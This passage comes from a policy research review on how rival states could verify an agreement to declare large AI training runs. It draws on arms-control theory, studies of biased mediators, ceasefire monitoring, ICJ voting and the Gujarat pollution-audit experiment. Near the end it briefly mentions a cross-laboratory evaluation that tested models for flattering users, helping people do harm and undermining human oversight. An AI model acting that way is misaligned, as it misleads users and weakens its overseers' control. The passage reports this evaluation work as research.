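O'Neill calls a system "sluggish" if it seldom signals guilt but is nearly always right when it does, and "hair-trigger" if it catches most violations but also raises many false alarms. Adding a right to drill for radioactivity wherever seismographs suggest an explosion makes a system sluggish. Cautious accusers benefit more from a sluggish system, and aggressive accusers from a hair-trigger one. A treaty body that fears making a false accusation would therefore gain most from a right to visit suspicious data centres before accusing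 anyone, while a hostile rival would make more use of power readings that flag nearly every violation along with many innocent sites.

Doubt about facts is common in real disputes. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supported the treaties, answered each one. By O'Neill's count, six of the disagreements were purely about facts, such as whether the Soviet Union had dismantled certain bombers. He adds that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations to weaken the agreements. Such accusations weaken an agreement even when they are wrong if people take any remaining doubt as proof that it was badly designed.

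### Coe and Vaynman on refusing inspection

Inspection games usually assume that inspectors already have access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse it. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the refusal, because a state can show what it is doing by opening its territory to inspection. Both sides would save the expense of an arms race, and military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016.

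In one model, two states, A and B, bargain over a dispute. In each round, A either takes a costly action, such as sanctions, war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring by A and whether to accept the settlement. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in weapons, which costs money and succeeds only some of the time. A may learn of the investment in the next round, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring. But opening up may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors see more than what they came to check.

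In a deal, A offers B better terms and B refrains from arming, with the terms at risk if A catches it. Two conditions must hold:

- A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would rather comply. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
- A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. This sets a maximum, the security requirement.

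If A's own intelligence already reaches the minimum, the states can make a deal without inspections. If it doesn't, they can make one only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Otherwise, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they arm or fight although both would be better off with a deal. This formalizes the transparency-security tradeoff.

The second condition concerns the verifier's interests entirely. B refuses access because it cannot trust A not to use the information, and may refuse even if it has nothing to hide about its weapons. Coe and Vaynman show that if access gave A no advantage, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

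A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how the two limits work. Suppose American intelligence alone would detect a secret Chinese training run 10% of the time, full access would add 80 percentage points, and deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection. China must then grant at least half of full access. Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 0.6 to the United States, and breaking it is worth 0.4 plus 0.25 times the share of full access it has. The United States will keep the deal as long as it has no more than 80% of full access, so any share from 50% to 80% would work. If the other secrets at the chip sites were worth twice as much to the United States, the upper limit would fall to 40%, which is less than deterrence requires, and there would be no deal.

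The declared-run agreement would need this to work in both directions. In an extension where either state can arm and monitor, Coe and Vaynman find that no agreement is possible if the tradeoff is too severe for even one side. A neutral monitor that revealed only whether each state was complying would in principle avoid the problem, but they note that both states would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies.

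### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. Together these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections largely because he feared for his own security.

The interwar case shows the difference between the two conditions. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so the Washington and London treaties limited large warships without any inspection. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that nobody needed inspections to count them. Aircraft were much harder to control, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections of German industry after 1918 had shown that checks on land and air forces could work, but Britain would not accept them at home.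 It feared that they would expose its military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, a friendly state, might then doubt that Britain could honour its promise of protection.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Unlike the 1970s limits, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. It became possible after the United States dropped its demand to inspect anywhere at any time and proposed regular access to one factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles.

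These cases fit the theory, but much of the evidence is officials' statements about the dangers of inspection, and officials can have other reasons for objecting. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders came to think their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The tradeoff seemed severe in 1983 but mild by 1987, partly because someone senior had questioned the generals.

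### Telling military from civilian use

The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by physical features, how states develop and deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A verifier has to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish, and if that technology is also widely integrated, the closer look reveals more about the rest of the inspected state's military and economy.

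They applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| Technology | Examples | What states have managed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with various forms of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | Narrow bans, often with intrusive inspections |
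| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can fall into this group. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States had no good way to show that the Shuttle did not belong on the list without exposing secrets about its other systems.

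"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) also places AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, because signs of military use would be hidden in software and many other systems will depend on AI. But the paper covers military AI applications and its data exclude components such as microprocessors, so a data centre's position has to be inferred from the paper's definitions. A data centre scores high on integration because many civilian and military users can share its chips. It scores low on distinguishability because an operator can switch from civilian to military work by loading different software, although the building itself is easy to recognise from its power supply and cooling. Daley places AI data centres awkwardly between missile silos and biotechnology.

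The declared-run agreement avoids some of this difficulty because it covers every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose. The verifier must tell training from other work, and large runs from small ones, but does not have to tell military work from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar period, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easy to verify but ruinous for the economy. A duty to declare burdens the economy far less than a ban does, so covering civilian and military uses alike may be more practical for AI.

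High integration is harder to overcome. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb. If states kept their largest training runs at sites with no military or intelligence work, AI inspections might carry similarly limited risks. Keeping these sites separate would be expensive, and a government that wanted its best chips available for defence might well refuse.

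### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Better technology often helps with inspection, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, cautions that it does not always, because technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage. In Vaynman's account, what matters is how the technology affects what a state can see on its own, whether the state can demonstrate control over the information collected, and how easily the other side can conceal things.

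Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder through a feedback loop. The inspected state, wary of what a rival's AI might infer from its data, shares less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Better analysis removes some of that doubt but makes it harder to tell what else the data might reveal, so the inspected state assumes the worst while the verifier asks for more. Politicians and officials at home then cite the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more access.

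The earlier example, in which both sides would accept access of between 50% and 80%, helps to show when this is true. Suppose new software makes the same access a quarter more revealing about secret runs and a quarter more useful to Washington for everything else. The least access Washington needs falls to 40%, and the most China will allow falls to 64%. A deal is still possible, with China sharing less. But if the software makes access 2.4 times as useful for everything else, China's ceiling falls to 33%, which is below Washington's floor, so no deal is possible. Daley's loop therefore occurs only if AI gets better at extracting secrets faster than it gets better at detecting violations, or if the inspected state cannot divide the data into small enough pieces. Daley gives reasons to worry about this but no measurements.

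Better satellites would instead widen the range of acceptable deals. If American intelligence could detect a secret run 30% of the time without any help, China would have to grant only 25% of full access. The obvious precedent is the arms control of the early 1970s, though Vaynman and Volpe doubt that better satellites made it possible. In 1962 Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 most of the missiles were in silos and looked nothing like the space programme, which did more than better cameras to help American analysts tell them apart. If they are right, agreement on AI may depend less on improving sensors than on making declared runs look different from other work.

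Daley's point about domestic politics holds even if the technology does not change. If Congress insisted on an 80% chance of detection in the example, China would have to grant 87.5% of full access, which is more than the ceiling allows. Daley's precedent is cavity decoupling, a way of muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a full test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be. O'Neill's result suggests that this dispute would continue after an agreement came into force, because good verification can make individual alarms harder to interpret.

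Daley's main remedy is "filterability", his term for letting the inspected state check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. This would keep the ceiling high while lowering the floor, much as the missile sensor did in 1987. He concedes that nobody knows whether it can work for frontier AI against a determined government, and that filtering the agreed channels would not limit what spies learn elsewhere.

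### States that expect a lasting lead

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that Daley is too quick to conclude that a state expecting a permanent lead would have little reason to sign. They observe that even a government that believes in superiority should want to spend as little as possible to get it. Suppose the leader in a race expects to win 90% of what is at stake and spend 20% on the race, while the other side expects to win 10% and spend 10%. The race would leave the leader with 70% and the other side with nothing, so both would do better with a settlement that gave them 80% and 20%.

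Such a settlement depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that weapons programmes advance only a little in each round, so the other side has time to react. That assumption fails if a single training run could secure a decisive lead. The leader must also believe that the laggard will keep honouring the settlement. If the agreement gives the laggard time to catch up, the leader loses the power that earned it the 80%, and it can foresee this before signing.

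The declared-run agreement offers the leader even less, since Daley's version includes no concessions in trade or territory to make up for what the leader gives away. The leader would tell its rival about the world's most advanced runs and learn about less advanced ones in return. It might still sign if it doubted its lead or feared a surprise. A confident leader would probably want compensation in advance, or monitoring limited enough to leave its lead intact.

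## Statistical studies of mediators, ceasefire monitors and arms inspectors

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on a few large arms races. Other researchers look for patterns across many treaties, mediations or ceasefires, such as whether biased mediators succeed more often than neutral ones. Few if any have measured how accurately verifiers with their own stakes report violations. The evidence therefore has to come from related subjects: who gets the right to inspect, what biased mediators achieve, whether monitored ceasefires last, and how judges vote when their own country is in court.

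### Who inspects under arms control agreements

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden keep a database of arms control agreements that, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, goes back to 1817. Part of it lists verification mechanisms, the separate arrangements for checking what an agreement requires. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, sorted 99 mechanisms from 31 agreements by who does the checking:

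| Who checks | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A treaty body or other outside body | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

In multilateral agreements, the parties verified each other in 53% of cases, a body that the treaty set up did so in 26%, and an external body in 21%. Rivals checking each other is the usual arrangement between two states, and is common even in larger groups. This counts against the view that only a neutral body can verify, since governments have repeatedly signed agreements without one. It doesn't show that rivals verify better, because two states may simply see no need to pay for a secretariat.

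Institutional bodies run 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the data, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. If the other four are party-on-party, 43% of institutional mechanisms allow for a challenge, compared with 5% of party-on-party ones. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. The size of the agreements could also explain it. Most members of a hundred-member treaty cannot afford their own inspectorate, so somebody else has to carry out the inspections they demand. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because only three bilateral mechanisms use an outside body.

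Institutional inspectors also get access to a whole area more often, while parties inspecting each other tend to examine particular items closely. For the declared-run agreement, this would suggest letting the two governments examine chips and logs at declared sites and having a treaty body search for hidden sites. This is only a pattern in what negotiators have accepted, but it fits the transparency-security tradeoff.

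Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. Their data offer little support for the first step, because the treaties they studied involve states checking other states, and a government supervising its own country's laboratories has quite different interests from a rival government's.

These figures are provisional. They come from a research sprint in April 2026 at which more than 20 teams worked for two days, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. Magnus Öberg, who leads the group that built the database, and his colleague Siri Jansson have written a chapter on verification since the nineteenth century, but the Centre still lists it as forthcoming. A treaty with six kinds of inspection counts six times, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow can dominate the bilateral column.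 Each mechanism counted is a right written into an agreement, which the parties may never have used.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team at the sprint, scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, from 54 to 59, followed by the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower could demand rigorous checks from the other and had reason to.

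The scoring favours such treaties. Miars and colleagues give the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to the inspector's independence, which they class as institutional architecture. The score does not measure whether inspectors caught violations. The Iran deal also fits poorly with the claim that agreements among many states produce weaker verification, because several powers negotiated it and the IAEA did the checking.

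### What biased mediators achieve

Most statistical studies of bias are about mediators, partly because researchers had Kydd's theory to test. They usually use regression, which estimates how much the outcome changes with the mediator's bias among conflicts that are alike in other measured ways, such as how long they lasted.

Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) studies disputes between states and separates two kinds of bias. Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024) explains that absolute bias is a leaning towards one side regardless of the mediator's ties to the other, while relative bias takes both relationships into account. A country with defence pacts with both sides is biased towards each in absolute terms but may be biased towards neither in relative terms. Savun argued that relative bias matters more, and found that both bias and knowledge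 of the disputants made mediators more successful.

The debate about bias may give too little attention to what third parties know. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that combatants find it harder to mislead experienced diplomats who know the country, the fighters and local civil society. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest that democratic governments are also more credible, because their press is more likely to expose any attempt to deceive the disputants, which would hurt them politically at home. Local knowledge or a democratic government could therefore make a verifier more believable even when it has a stake in the outcome.

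Researchers have used civil wars to test whether it matters which side a mediator favours. *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (Svensson 2007) compared mediators biased towards the government with those biased towards the rebels, and found that government-biased mediators were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. According to Menninga's account of the results, rebel-biased mediators had no effect on whether a settlement was reached.

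Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, explains this by what each side risks by signing. A settlement gives rebels recognition and power, and the government fears that they will misuse both. The rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator who is close to the government. If the same reasoning applies to inspection, a government makes a more convincing promise when it lets in inspectors from a rival rather than a friend, because it has more to lose if it cheats.

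*Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) examines the terms of peace agreements. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may hurry the parties into a poor agreement. Biased mediators, he argues, want to protect the side they favor, so they insist on guarantees, or they use their influence to make that side concede. Agreements with biased mediation were more likely to include power-sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice.

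Mediators biased toward rebels tended to produce agreements with political power-sharing and outside security guarantees, while those biased toward governments tended to produce territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government side. Svensson worries that such amnesties let human-rights abusers go free. A verifier with its own stake might likewise press for strong checks where they protect its side and be less concerned about the rest.

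Two other works cast doubt on the idea that bias is simply an advantage. Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, developed a formal model of major powers that intervene in disputes and supported it with evidence from American and British interventions in the Balkans. A settlement is likely when the power strongly favours one side, because both sides then expect it to use its military to enforce the deal. A settlement is also likely when the power is unbiased and looks for terms that both sides can accept. Talks tend to fail when the power favours one side only somewhat and the disputants doubt that it will fight.

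Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, uses qualitative evidence to argue that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. He also argues that third parties who could resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, the performance of actual mediators is a poor guide to what mediation could achieve.

Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, tried to combine the two sides of the debate by arguing that parties trust an impartial mediator to be fair and trust a mediator with an interest in the dispute to be capable, because an interested mediator is more willing to spend resources on it. In her data, neither quality made success more likely by itself, but the sum of the two did. Adding the two implies that more interest can make up for less impartiality at a fixed rate, which may not be true at the extremes.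 The sum is still a useful way to compare a treaty body that has little equipment with a rival that has plenty.

A team can also have both qualities. Menninga measured the balance of biases across all the mediators in a civil war, and found that teams with an ally on each side were more likely to get an agreement signed. This held only for small teams. Balance also affected whether the violence stopped, but not in the way she expected. Krishna and Morgan's two experts with opposite biases are similar in principle, though Menninga's mediators also reassure the two sides about each other's promises.

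The studies differ in what they compare:

| Study | Cases | What it compares | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savun, 2008 | Mediation between states | Absolute and relative bias | Success of the mediation |
| Svensson, 2007 | Mediation in civil wars, 1989–2003 | Leaning to the government or to the rebels | A negotiated settlement |
| Svensson, 2009 | 124 peace agreements, 1989–2004 | Biased and neutral mediation | Strong terms in the agreement |
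| Favretto, 2009 | Major powers, with Balkan cases | No bias, some bias and strong bias | A peaceful settlement |
| Beber, 2012 | Qualitative evidence | Biased and unbiased third parties | Resolving the dispute |
| Lee, 2013 | 294 mediations between states, 1945–1999 | Impartiality, interest and their sum | Whether mediation happens and succeeds |
| Menninga, 2024 | Mediation in civil wars, 1989–2005 | Balance of biases in the team | An agreement, and an end to violence |

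### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. A mediator can get the parties to sign an agreement with poor terms, and even an agreement with good terms may not stop the fighting. An article in E-International Relations criticises scholars who favour biased or forceful mediation for judging it almost entirely by the deals it produces, over periods too short to show whether peace lasts.

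*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compares three styles of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses rewards and threats, did most to produce formal agreements and end the crisis. Facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did most to reduce tension afterwards. A verifier's work is closer to facilitation, so studies that count only signed deals may underrate the help a verifier can give.

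A related problem is that Svensson's sample of 124 agreements leaves out talks that failed. In an invented example, neutral and biased mediators each make 50 attempts. The neutral ones reach 30 agreements, 10 of them with security guarantees, and the biased ones reach 15, 9 of them with guarantees. Among signed agreements, the biased mediators look much better, with guarantees in 60% instead of 33%, but the neutral mediators produced more agreements both with and without guarantees. Svensson's earlier study did examine whether mediators reached a settlement, but the study of these 124 agreements cannot.

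The definition of bias also matters. Svensson treats a mediation effort as biased if any of its mediators is, so some of his biased efforts also had neutral mediators. He thinks this combination might be particularly effective. Since Menninga found that nearly half of civil war mediation efforts from 1989 to 2005 had several mediators, part of the apparent advantage of bias could come from combining biased and neutral mediators. A regression that fits a straight line could also miss Favretto's pattern. If settlements followed 60% of unbiased interventions, 30% of moderately biased ones and 60% of strongly biased ones, such a regression on equal numbers of each would find no effect.

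The hardest problem to deal with is that nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random. Menninga notes that disputants tend to use mediation in difficult cases, which they cannot resolve alone. According to Svensson, the parties to civil wars accept it only in the most costly conflicts, though this does not hold for disputes between states. Svensson also found that insider mediators, such as religious leaders from the country at war, make a settlement more likely but generally seem to choose the easiest conflicts.

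Comparing the raw settlement rates of neutral and biased mediators can be misleading if one group takes harder conflicts. Suppose neutral mediators settle 70% of easy conflicts and 20% of hard ones, while biased mediators settle 80% and 30%. If the neutral mediators take 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, and the biased mediators take 20 easy and 80 hard, the neutral mediators settle 60 of their 100 conflicts and the biased ones only 40, even though the biased mediators are better at both kinds. Regression can correct this error if researchers can measure how hard each conflict is, but otherwise it may not.

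Selection may also happen more than once. Pospieszna and Schneider count at least three decisions that come before any agreement, beginning with the decision to use mediation. Lee used Heckman selection models, which jointly estimate whether mediation happens and how it turns out, and allow unmeasured causes to affect both. Such a model is most reliable when some known factor affects whether mediation happens but has no direct effect on its success. Such factors are hard to find in diplomacy. A mediator's closeness to the disputants, for example, plausibly affects both.

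The same problem would arise in any comparison of verifiers. Hostile states may choose to inspect each other because they trust nobody else, while a treaty body might end up inspecting small members that have little to hide. A count of violations by type of verifier would then partly reflect which states were inspected.

### Whether monitoring makes ceasefires last

Ceasefire monitoring is closer to verification than mediation is, because monitors check whether armed forces are keeping an agreement. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She asks whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts or merely reflect how much the parties already wanted peace.

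Fortna used hazard analysis because many of the ceasefires were still holding when her data ended, which would have made a simple average of their lengths misleading. Hazard analysis estimates the risk that fighting resumes at each point, given that it hasn't yet. If that risk is 2% a month, a ceasefire has about a 62% chance of lasting two years. Cutting the risk to 1% raises the chance to about 79%.

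Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after controlling for factors such as how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how the parties compared in strength. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. Joint commissions leave the parties themselves to deal with alleged breaches, as Washington and Moscow did under their bilateral treaties. Apparently, the parties can keep a misunderstanding from restarting a war without a separate body.

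In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Fortna studied peacekeeping after civil wars. Because peacekeepers do not go to conflicts at random, she first examined where they went, then compared how long peace lasted with and without them, controlling for conditions that might affect both. Peace lasted longer with peacekeepers. In a 2008 book on the same subject, she estimated that the risk of renewed war fell by more than half when peacekeepers were present.

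Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go to harder conflicts, so their apparent success is probably not a result of being sent to easy ones. Any difficulty she failed to measure would probably make them look less effective than they are. This argument assumes that the unmeasured difficulties follow the same pattern as the measured ones. It would be weaker if, for example, governments sent peacekeepers only where they had private assurances that both sides were tired of fighting.

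Besides monitoring, peacekeepers may stand between two armies, bring aid and make an attack more embarrassing for whoever starts it. Fortna's comparison includes all of this, so her work supports having outsiders present after a war but doesn't isolate the effect of their reports. It also doesn't compare monitors who have a stake in the outcome with monitors who don't. For an AI agreement, her work is better evidence that the agreement's terms can affect compliance than it is that neutral inspectors outperform rivals.

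### Judges whose own country is a party

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, provides more direct evidence of how a stake affects judgement, because its judges can sit in cases that involve their own countries. A state with no judge of its nationality on the court may choose one for its case, so both sides can have one. Gartner and Premack (2014), in *Mitigating Conflicts of Interest in Regional Governmental Organization Civil War Mediation*, look to national courts for lessons about managing bias, but unlike the ICJ, those courts usually try to remove a judge with a personal stake.

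*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, examined how the court's judges voted. Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour states about as wealthy as their own. There was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems, and little or no evidence that they favoured their state's military allies.

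Selection is less of a problem here than in the mediation studies, because all the judges in a case hear the same arguments. If states go to court only when their cases are strong, that could explain why one state's judge supports it, but not why judges from opposite sides both support their own countries. If each does so 90% of the time, they disagree in at least 80% of the cases they hear together, and if a dispute has only one right answer, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

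The judges may simply share their governments' assumptions about law and history, and a state that chooses a judge after a dispute has begun will look for someone sympathetic. Similarly, an inspected party with a say in who inspected its data centres could choose inspectors who already thought its records were adequate, and would not have to bribe anyone.

Even so, a partisan judge's vote can be informative. Suppose that each side is right half the time, and that a judge always supports her own state when it is right and supports it 80% of the time when it is wrong. She then votes for it 90% of the time, as the real judges do. Her support raises the chance that her state is right only from 50% to 56%, but a vote against it shows that it is wrong, because she never opposes it when it is right. Similarly, the friendly verifier's alarms in the earlier example were worth acting on, although its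 clearances meant little.

The court's design also limits the effect of judges' bias. It normally has 15 judges, so if two vote for opposite sides, their votes cancel out and colleagues with less at stake decide the case. A panel for the declared-run agreement could copy this by giving Washington and Beijing one vote each and the remaining votes to people from other countries. But panel members from states that resemble one of the parties might still lean towards it, as the finding about wealth suggests. A panel can also weigh only the evidence that somebody brings to it, so its votes cannot correct for an inspector who never looks for an undeclared training run.

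### Mediating and verifying are different tasks

Svensson lists four ways a biased mediator can be effective: protecting the favored side, revealing information, persuading the favored side to accept a deal, and making it harder for the other side to go back on its concessions. Of these, only revealing information closely resembles a verifier's main task. If biased mediators succeed mostly for the other reasons, their record is weak evidence of whether anyone would believe a biased inspector. Similarly, in Favretto's model, a strongly biased power succeeds because the disputants expect it to use force.

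The two tasks also differ in how easily outsiders can judge success. Everyone can see whether a mediator got an agreement, but a violation that a verifier missed may never come to light. Suppose one verifier detects 90% of violations, so parties cheat in only 2% of the 1,000 cases it inspects. Another detects 20%, and parties cheat in 10% of its 1,000 cases. The first reports 18 violations and misses 2, while the second reports 20 and misses 80. A researcher who counted reported violations would see almost no difference between them.

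The data are more useful for narrower questions. The arms control figures show that governments often accept rivals as inspectors. Fortna's work suggests that monitoring and other ceasefire terms have some effect, and the ICJ votes show that a stake can strongly affect how people judge the same evidence. However, most of the mediation studies that favour biased mediators concern civil wars, in which a recognised government faces a weaker rebel group. Those conflicts are very different from an agreement between two nuclear powers that both have intelligence services and data centres.

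A better test would give verifiers with different interests the same cases, whose true answers the organiser knows. Governments can't do this with real violations, but they could stage some before signing an agreement. In a trial data centre, the organiser could hide some large training runs among ordinary commercial work and send in American, Chinese and third-country teams separately. The organiser could then count how many runs each team missed and how many innocent customers it accused. The teams would have less at stake than in a real dispute, so the trial would probably understate the effect of bias. Unlike a study of past mediations, though, it would measure both kinds of error directly.

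## Auditors and AI evaluators who depend on those they check

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared what private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported about factory pollution with what a second team measured at the same plants. The auditors depended on the factories for income, much as the organisations that test AI models depend on developers for access and sometimes for money.

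### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to send the state regulator an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

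The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
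- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat visits also measured false reporting. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the other plants, without warning the auditors there. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting. But if the mismatches were due to chance, auditors would have reported too much pollution about as often as too little.

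The errors mostly favoured the plants. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat visits, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors had apparently picked numbers that showed compliance without attracting attention.

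Under the old rules, 56% of the repeat readings across all pollutants were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The new rules reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, about a third of the readings they reported as within the limit were false under the old rules, and about 8% under the new ones. Auditors under the old rules behaved much like the friendly verifier in the earlier example.

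In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator mostly punishing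 extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The first three changes began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but no comparison group received everything except accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. As an invented example, if a false report earns an auditor 10,000 rupees and a repeat visit always exposes it, then with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, lying is profitable unless exposure would cost the auditor more than 50,000 rupees. An auditor who earns almost nothing from honest work has little to lose, so repeat visits deter lying better when honest work pays more.

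### What a treaty could copy

If each laboratory and cloud provider covered by the declared-run agreement hired its own auditor, both countries could end up with Gujarat's old system, and each government would have good reason to doubt the other's reports.

Random assignment would be fairly easy to copy. The two governments could agree on a list of auditors and draw lots for each site. Each would want to strike names off the list, but the agreement would have to cap the number, or a government could remove every auditor known to be thorough. Both could also pay into a common fund several years ahead, so that neither could punish a harsh report by withholding the next payment.

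Repeat checks might especially suit rivals. If a rival's inspectors rechecked a random fifth of the audits, an auditor who falsified five reports would face a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The rival would not have to visit most sites, so it would learn fewer secrets than if it did every audit itself. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy because it requires a reliable answer to compare with theirs. The colleges in Gujarat could sample the same chimney again a few days later. Inspectors can recount chips, but a finished training run leaves only records, and a recheck would be only as reliable as the logs or sensors that produced them.

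Only compulsion requires an authority above both sides. The regulator could close a plant for not submitting an audit, although about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. It could also cut off electricity to a plant that an audit showed to be far over the limit, and without that threat, accurate reports might have changed nothing. Nobody has that power over the United States or China. Each could only threaten to retaliate or leave the agreement, and a party that disliked its assigned auditor could refuse to let the auditor in.

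The Gujarat experiment is also a single case over two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. In every audit market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor.

### Two laboratories test each other

AI developers do much of their own safety testing, but in 2025 two competitors tested each other's models, which is closer to how parties to an agreement would verify each other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors such as flattering users, helping people do harm and undermining human oversight. OpenAI (2025) reported on its tests of Anthropic's models the same day. Each company ran its in-house tests on models the other had already released, and at least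 in Anthropic's tests, some safeguards outside the models were off.

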